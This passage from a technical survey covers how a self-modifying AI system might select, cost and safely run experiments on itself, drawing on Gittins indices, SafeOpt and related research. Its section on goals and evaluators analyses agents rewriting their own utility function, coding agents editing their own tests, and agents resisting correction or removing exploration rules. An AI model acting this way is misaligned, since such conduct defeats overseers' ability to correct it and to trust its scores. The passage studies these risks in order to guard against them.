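A box's index is the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of index and stops when the best reward found so far is at least as large as the highest index of any unopened box.

Suppose a system may remove only one of two modules, E and F, and only after testing it. Removing E has a 40% chance of saving 30 and otherwise saves nothing, and the test costs 6. Removing F has an 80% chance of saving 14 and otherwise saves nothing, and the test costs 4. F looks better on both of the simpler rules, with a net value of 7.2 against 6 and a value per unit cost of 2.8 against 2. But E has the higher index:

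E: 0.4 × (30 − g) = 6, so g = 15

F: 0.8 × (14 − g) = 4, so g = 9

The system should therefore test E first, stop if the test shows that removing E would save 30, and otherwise test F. This saves an average of 10.3 after subtracting the costs of testing. If the system starts with F, it should then test E whatever it finds, because E's index of 15 is higher than either possible result for F. It therefore always runs both tests and averages 8.7, whereas starting with E gives it a 40% chance of not needing to test F.

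Weitzman proved that no other policy has a higher average payoff under his assumptions, but self-experiments often break them. Modules interact, so testing one can change the estimates for others. A system may also be free to act without testing, which Weitzman's model doesn't allow. For example, removing A and B untested is worth 3 on average.

### The Gittins-index policy

Xie, Astudillo and colleagues adapted the rule to related options. Their policy updates its model after every test, then calculates each index as if the remaining options were independent. They call the index the Pandora's Box Gittins index because Weitzman's index is a special case of the Gittins index, which solves a wider class of search problems.

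For a fixed budget, the policy multiplies all costs by a factor λ, as in the example with eight pairs. If the options are independent and spending only has to stay within the budget on average, some value of λ makes the policy optimal. Since the right value is hard to know in advance, one version starts with a high λ and halves it whenever the stopping rule would end the search.

In simulations, the Gittins policies did best on problems of moderate difficulty. They matched or beat the alternatives on two of three applied problems, pest control and landing a simulated spacecraft. On the third, a robot pushing objects, the basic Gittins policy did poorly and policies based on expected improvement did best. On the hardest synthetic problems, with 32 dimensions and equal costs, no policy beat random search within the budget. A system with very many possible interventions and a small budget could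 also do no better than random search.

### Deciding when to stop

Under Weitzman's rule, the search stops when no untested option has an expected improvement greater than its cost. If the system has found that removing E saves 30, testing F has an expected improvement of 0 and a cost of 4, so the system stops. Xie, Cai and colleagues extended this stopping rule to related options in 2025.

The researchers proved that, combined with either the Gittins index or expected improvement per unit cost, this rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first test, because every later test has an expected improvement at least as large as its cost. The guarantee matters because many other stopping rules did worse in the researchers' experiments than stopping immediately. Those rules ignored costs and kept searching for small improvements.

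The guarantee assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. A self-model with no terms for triples would stop without finding a three-way backup. Even a correct model can produce a false signal to stop early on, when a few new results change its settings a lot. Xie and colleagues therefore did not let any rule stop the search during the first 20 tests. Twenty tests would be more than a third of the largest pair budget in Tomaszewski's Experiment B.

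On 35 machine-learning tuning problems, their rule ranked in the top three of seven on 21 to 28, depending on the cost level and the policy it was paired with. On a benchmark for choosing the size of an image classifier, it was competitive on one dataset, but simpler rules did better on the other two. One of these simpler rules stopped when the best result had not changed for five tests.

The rule can also stop too soon, because it looks only one test ahead. For example, the two joint tests with a 40% error rate are worth 0.72 together but nothing separately. If each cost 0.1, the rule would run neither and miss a net value of 0.52.

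### The cost of choosing

Scoring possible tests takes computation that the system could have used to run them. In their 1991 general treatment of this trade-off, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the eventual decision minus the computation's cost. In its one-step form, this is the net value of an experiment, with thinking in place of testing. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the system should act when no further computation has a positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same principle to how long a language model should reason. For a system choosing between self-experiments, the principle means close comparisons are rarely worth much effort. If two tests have net values of 4.0 and 3.9, finding out which is better can gain only 0.1.

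Working out the value of a computation takes computation too, so in many cases choosing perfectly would never save as much as it used. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that perfect selection is intractable and may do worse than no selection, which often reaches the same answer with less computation. But a modest amount of selection can help. Nicholas Hay and colleagues used the one-step value of computation to choose which simulations a planning program should run. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) reports that they and another team improved Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures, by using the value of information only to choose between the immediate moves.

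A system can estimate in advance whether a selection policy will pay. Suppose random selection needs 56 tests to reach some level of accuracy, and a better policy needs only 28. The policy saves 28 tests, but if it rescores 250 candidates in each of 28 rounds, it performs 7,000 scorings. It saves computation only if:

7,000 × cost of one scoring < 28 × cost of one test

One scoring must therefore take less than 1/250 of the compute of a test. Suppose a test runs the network on 12,000 inputs, and one prediction by the self-model takes about as much compute as running the network on one input. Scoring a candidate with an ensemble of 20 self-models then takes 1/600 of the compute of a test. All 7,000 scorings take about as much compute as 12 tests, which leaves the equivalent of 16 tests for refitting the ensemble after each round. Nested Monte Carlo with a million evaluations per candidate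 would take as much compute as 83 tests for a single score, so it would use more compute than it saved.

The result depends on how many tests the policy saves. If the policy needed 51 tests instead of 56, a scoring would have to cost less than 1/2,550 of a test, and even the ensemble would exceed that limit. The result also depends on what a test costs. When a test interrupts an important service or wears out a robot, avoiding it may justify a lot of computation.

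Zhang, Zheng and Wang made this break-even calculation for a model they trained on exact tests from earlier prompts to predict which estimates would need checking on later ones. Where the model helped, they projected that it would take between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to make up for the computation used in training, at the smallest budget they tried. In shorter analyses, it was better to use that computation for more exact tests. In some cases, using the model was not worthwhile even over 10,000 prompts. On the name-completion task with Qwen2.5-7B and 16 exact tests per prompt, its error was 29% higher than that of checking the largest estimates with the same total computation.

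Scoring candidates to choose the next test becomes harder to justify as the number of candidates grows. If a policy halves the number of tests but rescores all N candidates each round, it saves compute only if scoring one candidate takes less than 1/N of the compute of a test. A network with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs, so scoring every pair would almost never meet that limit in practice. The system could instead score 25 pairs drawn at random each round. This would raise the limit to 1/25 of a test, provided that the best of the 25 was still good enough to halve the number of tests.

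## Keeping self-experiments safe

An operator can justify spending more resources on a test if its expected value is high enough, but no amount of expected value may override a safety limit on the probability or size of harm.

Self-experiments can do harm in three ways. The system may fail during the experiment, for example by giving users wrong answers while some components are off. The experiment may also do lasting damage, such as breaking a robot's leg or overwriting weights that nobody had saved. It may also change the system's goals or its evaluator, the program that scores its experiments. This last harm is the hardest to detect because the changed evaluator may score the change as an improvement, and it will also score every later experiment.

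### How SafeOpt expands from known-safe settings

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a form of Bayesian optimisation that tries to avoid even a single unsafe trial. The user supplies a safety measure f, a limit h that f must not fall below, and at least one setting already known to be safe. The user also supplies a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that f can change per unit of distance between two settings. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended the method to several safety limits at once. With a single limit, each round has four steps:

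1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far, and calculate a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) for every setting x. The bounds lie β standard deviations below and above the model's mean.
2. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could still turn out to be the best, and those where a good result would add new settings to the set.
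4. Test whichever of these settings has the widest gap between its bounds.

For example, a system could turn down both backup units from the gradient example by the same fraction r instead of switching them off. This lowers the output from 1 to 1 − r². Suppose the output must not fall below 0.7 and the measurements have no noise. The output changes by at most 2 per unit of r, so L = 2.

At first, only r = 0 is known to be safe, with an output of 1. Step 2 then allows any r up to (1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.15. A test at 0.15 gives an output of 0.9775, which extends the safe set to 0.29. Further tests at the edge extend it to 0.40, 0.47 and 0.51. The edge moves towards the true limit of 0.55 but never crosses it. The drop in output in the first test also reveals the backup, because turning down two idle units would not change the output.

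Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that if the bounds hold throughout the run with probability 1 − δ, the method avoids every unsafe setting with at least that probability. It also eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can reach safely. The method will never reach a better setting if an unsafe region separates that setting from the starting point.

### Tuning a drone's controller

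Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt to tune a robot's controller, the program that turns its measured position into commands. They tuned two numbers that set how strongly a small four-rotor drone reacts to errors in its position and speed. The search range included settings that would certainly crash the drone. They started from a stable setting that flew poorly, and counted any setting that performed significantly worse as unsafe.

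In each trial, the researchers commanded the drone to move one metre and measured its flight for five seconds. None of the 30 trials was unsafe, and the final controller responded quickly and smoothly. The researchers then tuned a more sophisticated controller, with and without safety constraints. Tuning without the constraints explored more widely and eventually tested an unsafe setting.

These experiments did not fully follow the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant, relied on the Gaussian process alone to judge safety, and fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value can be too cautious to allow much testing. They note that a fixed β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. Thirty safe trials are also limited evidence. Even if the trials were independent, a method with a failure rate of nearly 10% per trial would complete 30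 without a failure about 5% of the time.

### The smoothness bound that users rarely know

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, object that such shortcuts remove the guarantee. In the theory, β has two parts:

β = B + a term that depends on the noise, the data and δ

B is an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how rough the function is by the standards of the Gaussian process. Functions that vary rapidly have larger norms. Mathematicians understand the norm well, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical bound on it from realistic knowledge of the function, except in trivial cases. Every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4.

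They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function whose norm they knew, with three ways of setting β:

| How the researchers set β | Runs with at least one unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the formula, with a norm that was too low | 1,338 |
| From the formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The formula was supposed to keep the number of unsafe runs below about 100. All these runs used one function, so the exact figures are weak evidence about other problems. In a separate check on 100 functions, the bounds with β = 2 failed for 27% of data sets on average, but this share varied greatly from function to function. A user therefore can't tell from a few successes on other problems whether the rule of thumb is safe for a new one.

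Assuming a very high norm does not solve the problem, because the bounds may become so wide that no new setting ever qualifies as safe and the search stops at its starting point. It is also unclear what would count as very high for a function that nobody has measured.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a repair called LoSBO, which uses only the Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the measurement error to decide what is safe. After a test at x gives the result y, it adds a setting x′ to the safe set if:

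y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, and the value at x′ can be lower than that by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If both bounds are right, LoSBO is certain, not just likely, to test only safe settings. The Gaussian process still chooses among the safe settings, so a bad model can only waste tests. LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee that it will explore everything it can safely reach, although it explored well in the researchers' simulations.

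Whether this is progress depends on which bound a user is more likely to know. Fiedler and colleagues think engineers can often say how fast a quantity could change. They accept that a system can't safely estimate L by testing, because those tests would already have to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues had dropped L because they found the Gaussian process more intuitive to specify. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) says that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. It instead proposes an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data, with a proof of safety. *PACSBO* (2024) also removes the need to know the norm in advance. But *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that nobody can ensure such algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical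 bound on the norm.

If the system in the two-unit example wrongly assumed L = 0.5, its first test could be at r = 0.6, where the output is 0.64, already below the limit. A network can also contain backups for which no value of L is right. For example, the output might stay at 1 until both units fall below half strength and then drop to 0. With L = 2, the system would test 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, see no change, and cause a complete failure at 0.60. A system that can read its own weights could look for such thresholds or calculate a bound on L from them, which a robot can't do for its body. For a deep network, though, this bound may be so loose that the steps become tiny.

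### The damaged humanoid

SafeOpt also needs a setting known to be safe, and a newly damaged system may not have one. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues therefore tried to make unsafe trials rarer without ruling them out. They simulated the iCub, a fragile humanoid robot that costs about €250,000, and had it learn to crawl with damaged joints.

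Before the damage, a simulation of the intact robot produced about 1,500 ways of crawling and recorded the speed and contact forces of each. The damaged robot then searched this collection for one that still worked. A trial was unsafe if the total contact force exceeded a threshold. Papaspyros and colleagues compared three search methods on four kinds of damage, with 30 trials per run and 20 runs for each of four collections:

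| How the search treated safety | Median number of unsafe trials out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No safety term, speed only | About 29 |
| Low force as a separate objective | More than 22 |
| Low force as a constraint | Fewer than 10 for three kinds of damage, 14 for the other |

The method with a separate objective did badly because it searched for the whole range of trade-offs between speed and force, including fast and dangerous ones. The constrained method multiplied the expected improvement in speed by the probability that the force would stay below the threshold. It also found faster safe ways of crawling than the other two methods, and the difference was statistically significant for every kind of damage except a locked shoulder with an angled elbow.

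But even this constraint was not a safety limit, because a large enough expected improvement could outweigh a high risk. A trial with an expected improvement of 10 and a 30% chance of being safe scores 3, which beats a perfectly safe trial with an expected improvement of 2. A true limit would exclude the risky trial regardless of its score. Several unsafe trials per run may be acceptable in a simulation, but a single one could break a real iCub.

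### When the dangerous result is the informative one

SafeOpt can learn about danger from safe settings nearby. If a system has no such settings to test, safety and information can conflict directly.

In the earlier two-module example, A and B have a 10% chance of backing each other up, and removing both loses 60 if they do. Suppose the system has to run the joint test while serving users, and the test does harm of 50 if the modules are backups. The expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the test's decision value is 6. Under a policy that only subtracts expected harm, the test still has a net value of 1 before other deductions. A safety limit that allows at most a 1% chance of this harm forbids the test, because the chance is 10%.

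The system could first run the approximate test, which is right 80% of the time and can be done safely. After n independent results that all indicate the modules are dispensable, the probability that they are backups is:

P = 0.1 × 0.2ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ)

Removing the modules is then still the best choice without further testing, so the joint test is worth 60 × P, the loss it would be expected to prevent:

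| Favourable approximate results | Chance of harm from the live test | Allowed under a 1% limit? | Decision value of the live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | No | 6 |
| 1 | 2.7% | No | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.7% | Yes | 0.41 |

With the cost of 2 used earlier, the joint test is worth running only if P is above 3.3%, but the limit allows it only if P is at most 1%, so no value of P satisfies both conditions.

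The results also have to be as reliable and independent as the system believes. Repeating the same estimate on the same inputs adds no information, and neither does a gradient-based test that always reports "dispensable". If the system mistook two such reports for independent results with 80% accuracy, it would calculate a risk of 0.7% and run the live test when the true risk was still 10%.

The conflict can also be put in bits. Suppose the only question is whether a test will do harm, and running it settles the answer. Under a 1% limit, the system may run the test only if it is already at least 99% sure that the test is harmless. The remaining uncertainty is at most:

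−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.08 bits

A limit on the probability that a test is unsafe also caps how much the system can learn, on average, from a permitted test about whether that test is safe. The cap is 0.29 bits for a 5% limit and 0.01 bits for a 0.1% limit. It does not apply to what the test reveals about other things, and SafeOpt makes progress by using that information. For example, turning two units down by 15% is nearly harmless and gives information about turning them down by 30%.

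A limit that covers only experiments can make the system more dangerous. It would forbid the live test, which has a 10% chance of losing 50, but let the system remove the modules without testing them, at a 10% risk of losing 60. The system would remove them because removal has an expected value of 3. The limit therefore has to cover the decisions that follow the tests too. The system must then keep the modules until it has better evidence.

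### Copies, checkpoints and reversible trials

The easiest way to avoid the conflict is to run the test on an exact copy of the system that serves no users. The joint test still provides 0.47 bits, and a failure affects nobody. The copy doesn't have to be exact. If it revealed a backup only half the time and never raised a false alarm, the test would be worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3, which is more than the live test's value of 1 after subtracting the expected harm.

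A checkpoint, a saved version of the system, protects against lasting damage when a second copy is too expensive to run. It has to include everything the trial might change, such as the weights, memory, files and the state of any ongoing training. Restoring it doesn't undo anything that happened outside the system during the trial. A copy that can send messages or write to a shared database needs the same care as the original, because its actions can have the same effects.

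The system should also check that a trial it calls reversible has left its normal behaviour intact. In the image-classifier study, Tomaszewski compared each network's outputs on undamaged inputs before and after repair, using the Jensen–Shannon discrepancy, a measure that is 0 when two sets of output probabilities are identical. The method rejected any repair that scored above 0.002, regardless of how much protection it was expected to give. This check showed that the supposedly reversible repairs on CIFAR-10 had changed the networks' normal behaviour.

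An average of this kind can hide a serious change, though. If the discrepancy is the standard divergence in bits, averaged over the inputs, a score of 0.002 could mean that a probability of 50% moved by about five percentage points on every input, or that the output changed completely on one input in 500. An operator who cares about rare inputs would need a second limit on the largest change, or a separate test set for those inputs.

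### Where a copy misleads

A test on a copy gives the wrong result when the copy differs from the original in a way that matters for the test. Papaspyros and colleagues warn that a simulation of an intact robot poorly predicts what is safe after damage. The fastest ways of moving often depend heavily on particular limbs, so they can become the most harmful when those limbs fail. Tests on an old checkpoint of a network can mislead in the same way if the system has since deleted a backup that the checkpoint still contains.

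A short trial can also miss problems that appear later. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated a six-legged robot that first tested each gait for only 0.75 seconds. A gait that did well for that long could deteriorate when the robot continued to use it. The robot also could not return to a standard position between trials. Each trial began with the pose and speed left by the previous movement, so a bad trial could spoil the next one.

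Kim's method used earlier simulations of longer runs with damaged legs to predict how well each gait would hold up. It chose gaits by a pessimistic estimate, the predicted mean minus a fraction of the standard deviation, and stopped after two failed tests in a row. In 108 test cases, its final gaits scored 0.106 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than those of a comparison method that started from the intact robot's performance. The share of cases with a very poor final gait was 27.8 percentage points lower. Kim's development tests suggest that the pessimistic estimates were the clearest reason for the improvement. The method has no formal safety guarantee, and Kim does not claim one.

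A copy of an AI system that passes a test over a thousand short conversations could still fail during a task that lasts for hours. After a copy passes, a sensible next step is to make the change for a small share of real work, with an automatic return to the checkpoint if a safety measure falls below its limit.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If one mistake can permanently stop the system from continuing, it needs to limit the total risk across trials as well as the risk of each one. Over 100 independent trials, each with a 1% chance of irreversible harm, the probability of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that probability below 1% would require a limit of about 0.01% per trial. A trial under that limit could provide at most 0.0015 bits of information about whether that trial is safe.

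Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved in 2020 that this problem is unavoidable for agents whose performance eventually approaches the best possible in every computable environment. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because some action it has neglected might lead to something better. But the same action might lead to a trap, a state from which the agent can't recover, and the agent can't rule that out without trying the action. They showed that, under an assumption about the environment, the agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

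Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this result by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. The assumption is reasonable for a network that switches units off and on again, but not for one that overwrites its only saved weights. A system can also avoid the result by giving up the guarantee and accepting that it may never find some better versions of itself.

Cohen and colleagues took this approach with an agent that learns from a mentor. The agent explores only by handing control to the mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. It is guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance, a more modest aim than the best possible performance.

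Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell later studied how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help to avoid catastrophe. They found that, in general, it must keep asking at a constant rate or it will almost certainly cause one. But if the agent can apply advice to similar situations, and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where catastrophes can't happen, then the share of occasions on which it has to ask falls towards zero over time, and so does its additional risk compared with the mentor.

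Berkenkamp and colleagues similarly allow for a version of SafeOpt that stops and asks an expert whenever conditions change and no setting is known to be safe. For self-experiments, the main difficulty is finding someone who knows the answer. An engineer may know not to overwrite the only saved weights but have no idea whether modules A and B back each other up. If the engineer's guess is right 80% of the time, it is as useful as the approximate test. Mentors are therefore most useful for ruling out whole classes of dangerous interventions in advance.

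### Changes to goals and evaluators

Copies and checkpoints help less against a change to the system's goals, because the changed system must still choose to restore the old version. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses which agents would make such a change. In the paper's model, an agent has a utility function, which scores how well things are going, and a policy, which determines its actions. Each action can affect the world and replace the agent's future policy or utility function.

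They give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility function to 1, whatever happens in the game. Suppose that it now wins 60% of its games, scores 1 for each win, and would win only 10% after the change because it would no longer care about winning. The decision depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Agent | Utility function it uses | Behaviour it expects after the change | Expected score without the change | Expected score with it |
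|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Either | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The current one | Same as now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | The current one | Careless play | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent and may make it by accident, since it doesn't realise that the change will affect its play. The realistic agent refuses, because by its current standards the change would make things worse. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. They show that if the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

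An agent can make the ignorant agent's mistake without deliberately editing itself. Everitt and colleagues say a Mars rover modifies itself if it drives into a rock and damages its computer, because it will act differently afterwards. An AI system would make the same mistake if it switched off the component that checks its results, then planned its next steps as though that component were still working.

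A system that experiments on itself should score every change with the evaluator that existed before the change. Otherwise, an edit that makes the evaluator more lenient counts as progress. The need for this rule is most obvious for coding agents that can edit their own tests. The system also has to predict how it will behave after the change, as the realistic agent does.

The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility functions depend on the modifications themselves, and that the agent knows how each action would modify it. Everitt and colleagues give the agent the power to make any modification at any time, so the result also covers agents with less power. But it does not cover an agent that leaves its utility function alone and tampers with the information that goes into it, such as a chess program that alters the board to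 show a win.

Keeping the original goals is also not always what the designers want. Everitt and colleagues list three problems:

- If the original utility function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it.
- If the designers want the utility function to improve as the agent learns, the agent may change itself so that it stops learning.
- If the agent explores partly at random, it may remove this exploration, because random actions usually lower its expected utility.

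The last problem affects the choice of self-experiments. A realistic agent that trusted its self-model would consider random tests of that model a waste, and could delete the rule that requires them.

The hardest assumption to meet in self-experiments is that the agent knows how each action would modify it, because a system runs such experiments when it doesn't know what a change will do. Everitt and colleagues name learning about these consequences as an important next step for their theory. Until a system can predict them reliably, its own judgement is a weak safeguard. The operator can instead keep the evaluator, the safety limits and the rule for random tests in a separate program that the system can't edit, and exclude them from the allowed interventions.

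## Combining information, decisions, cost and safety in one policy

An acquisition policy can put the four considerations together in the following order, with the safety limit applied before any values are compared:

1. List the candidate tests, including cheaper versions and versions that run on a copy.
2. Remove every test that breaches the safety limit, and rule out any later action that would breach it.
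3. Estimate the decision value of each remaining test. Add a small weight for each bit of information on which no known decision depends.
4. Subtract the cost, including any expected harm that the limit allows.
5. Where a cheap test could make an expensive one unnecessary, score the whole sequence as one plan.
6. Run the first test in the best plan.
7. Update the self-model with the result.
8. Start again from step 1, and stop when no plan is worth its cost.

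*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026) describes a simpler policy of this kind for configuring mobile networks. The policy picks the setting with the highest expected information gain per unit cost from those it estimates to be safe. It plans only one test ahead because planning further would take too much computation.

The weight in step 3 can fall to zero once the system knows enough. The method in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) pushes a controller under strict safety constraints to explore only until its uncertainty falls below a threshold. Stopping in step 8 can also be temporary. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) shows that when conditions keep changing, the best policy is to wait until the value of new information has grown to match its fixed cost.

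### The two-module example completed

As before, modules A and B have a 10% chance of backing each other up, and removing both gains 10 if they are dispensable and loses 60 if not. The system can run the approximate test once, at a cost of 0.5 and with 80% accuracy. The joint test is always right. It costs 2 and does expected harm of 5 on the live system, or costs 3 and harms nobody on an exact copy. With the weight on general information set to zero, the plans compare as follows:

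| Plan | Expected total | Chance of removing needed modules |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 3 | 10% |
| Approximate test only | 5.5 | 2% |
| Joint test on the live system (forbidden) | 2 | 0% |
| Joint test on a copy | 6 | 0% |
| Approximate test, then the copy only after a warning | 6.52 | 2% |

Under the last plan, the system always ends up removing dispensable modules, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The approximate test misses a backup 2% of the time, which loses 1.2 on average, and running it costs 0.5. It gives a warning 26% of the time, so the copy test costs 0.78 on average. Subtracting these three amounts from 9 leaves 6.52.

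A one-step policy that maximises net value would choose the copy test and miss this plan. It scores the approximate test as if the system had to decide immediately afterwards, so the score leaves out the copy tests that a favourable result would make unnecessary. The loss here is only 0.52, but it can be much larger. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017) identifies settings in which choosing the best next observation is optimal. It also gives an example in which someone who chooses this way repeats one observation forever and never fully learns the answer.

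If the joint test were safe on the live system at a cost of 2, running it first would give 7.0, compared with 6.78 for starting with the approximate test. The safety requirement moves the joint test to a copy, which raises its cost from 2 to 3 and makes it better to start with the approximate test. The two orders are equally good when the joint test costs about 2.3. Ranking tests by value per unit cost would put the approximate test first in both cases, which is correct only when the joint test has to run on a copy.

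The 1% limit has so far applied only to tests, but it should also cover removal. The copy test is then the only plan in the table that passes. If the system can run a second approximate test whose errors are independent of the first, it could remove the modules when both results are favourable and run the copy test if either gives a warning. This plan gives 6.63, more than any plan in the table, including those that break the limit, and has a 0.4% chance of removing needed modules.

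Limiting risk can improve results when a policy chooses badly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) tested a learner that favoured the data it was most uncertain about, which were also the most likely to violate an artificial constraint. Limiting the risk of violations sometimes made its predictions more accurate.

### How much the best plan depends on the numbers

The 10% prior and the 80% accuracy are both estimates. If the accuracy stays at 80%, the limit covers only tests, and the system can run one approximate test, the best plan changes with the prior:

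| Chance that the modules are backups | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 2.4% | Remove them without testing |
| 2.4% to 13.8% | Approximate test, then the copy after a warning |
| 13.8% to 50% | Copy test immediately |
| 50% to 82% | Approximate test, then the copy only if there is no warning |
| Above 82% | Keep them without testing |

If the prior stays at 10%, the two-stage plan is best when the approximate test is between 74% and 95% accurate. Below that range the system should go straight to the copy, and above it the approximate test is enough by itself.

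Small errors in these estimates matter little. If the true prior is 15%, the two-stage plan gives 5.33, compared with 5.5 for the copy. If the true accuracy is 70%, it gives 5.68 instead of 6. The type of error matters more, because the expected total of the plan is:

8.2 − 5.7 × miss rate − 2.7 × false-alarm rate

If the plan used the gradient-based test, which is right 90% of the time but misses every backup, it would give 2.5, less than the 3 from not testing. The operator should therefore measure the miss rate separately. This takes many checks, since 100 random pairs of modules like A and B would include only about ten backups.

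### Weighted sums and safety limits

The simplest alternative to a limit on harm is a weighted sum that counts harm as another cost. This assumes that enough benefit can make up for any amount of harm. At full weight, the live test's expected harm of 5 reduces its total to 2, which is worse than no test. Halving the weight on harm raises the total to 4.5, so the live test ranks above no test.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that such a change can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is visible. They also point out that no weight may give the same answer as the limit. Suppose three tests have values of 0, 4 and 10 before counting risk, and risks of 0%, 1% and 2%. A 1% limit selects the test worth 4. No weighted sum can select it, because the penalty for each percentage point of risk would have to be more than 6 to rank it above the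 riskier test and less than 4 to rank it above the risk-free one.

Ramirez and colleagues showed this difficulty in a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. A method that adjusted the weight during training reached the target with 15 of 20 settings. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They accept that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, and that weights are often better for preferences without a clear threshold. Preferences about compute and general information have no clear threshold, so the procedure above adds them up and reserves the limit for serious harm.

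Tomaszewski made the same division when repairing image classifiers, first excluding repairs that changed normal behaviour by more than a set limit, then ranking the rest by their predicted protection minus a quarter of its standard deviation. A repair with a more uncertain prediction therefore needed higher predicted protection to rank equally.

A limit on average harm can also be a bad choice. If the limit is an average expected harm of 1 per test, a system could run the live test, which has an expected harm of 5, and stay within the limit by running four harmless tests first. *Safety by Design* (2026) instead proposes an algorithm that keeps the actual cost of every round below a threshold with high probability. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the expected cost of a run, and notes that this doesn't guarantee a low cost on every run.

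A limit can be too restrictive if the system never tries to extend what it knows to be safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) illustrates how an agent that searches only the policies it currently knows to be safe can miss the best one, and proposes deliberately enlarging that set. During real trials, its agent tracks the costs so far and switches to a cautious policy when continuing would risk exceeding the limit.

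### Giving safety strict priority

Under strict priority, the system compares options by safety alone and considers other values only to break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain that no single utility number can represent such preferences. Ordinary expected utility theory assumes continuity, which means that for any good, middling and terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible one is as attractive as the middling one. Strict priority violates this assumption because even a tiny chance of the terrible outcome makes the gamble worse than the middling outcome.

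They show that strict priority has a technical advantage over limits on expected harm. Under strict priority, there is always a best policy that makes a fixed choice in each situation, whereas the best policy under a limit may have to choose at random. For example, a system could bring a test with a 2% risk within a 1% limit by tossing a coin to decide whether to run it. To prevent this, an operator must apply the limit to the test itself, after the coin toss.

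In the two-module example, strict priority selects the copy test, which carries no risk and gives 6. But if the copy had a one-in-a-billion chance of harming someone, the system would keep both modules without testing and gain nothing. Estimated risks are almost never equal, so tiny estimation errors would usually decide which test to run, and information and cost would hardly matter. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody should trade off, which may be uncommon. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that strict moral priorities are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes are uncertain, though it is still possible if there is a reliable way to move to a safe state.

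A weighted sum can imitate strict priority if the less important values are bounded. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent separate scores for deferring to humans, preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that the bounded task score can't outweigh the safety scores. If the task score were unbounded, a large enough reward for the task could outweigh them.

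### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, combine payoffs and information in a ratio instead of a sum. Their method is for a long series of choices in which every action earns a payoff and may also teach the agent something. In each round, it minimises:

(expected regret)² / expected information about which action is best

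The regret is how much less the agent expects to earn this round than the best action would earn. Minimizing the ratio may require choosing at random between two actions, but never more than two. Russo and Van Roy prove that over T rounds, the total expected regret is at most √(Ψ × H × T), where Ψ is the average value of the ratio and H is the initial uncertainty about which action is best.

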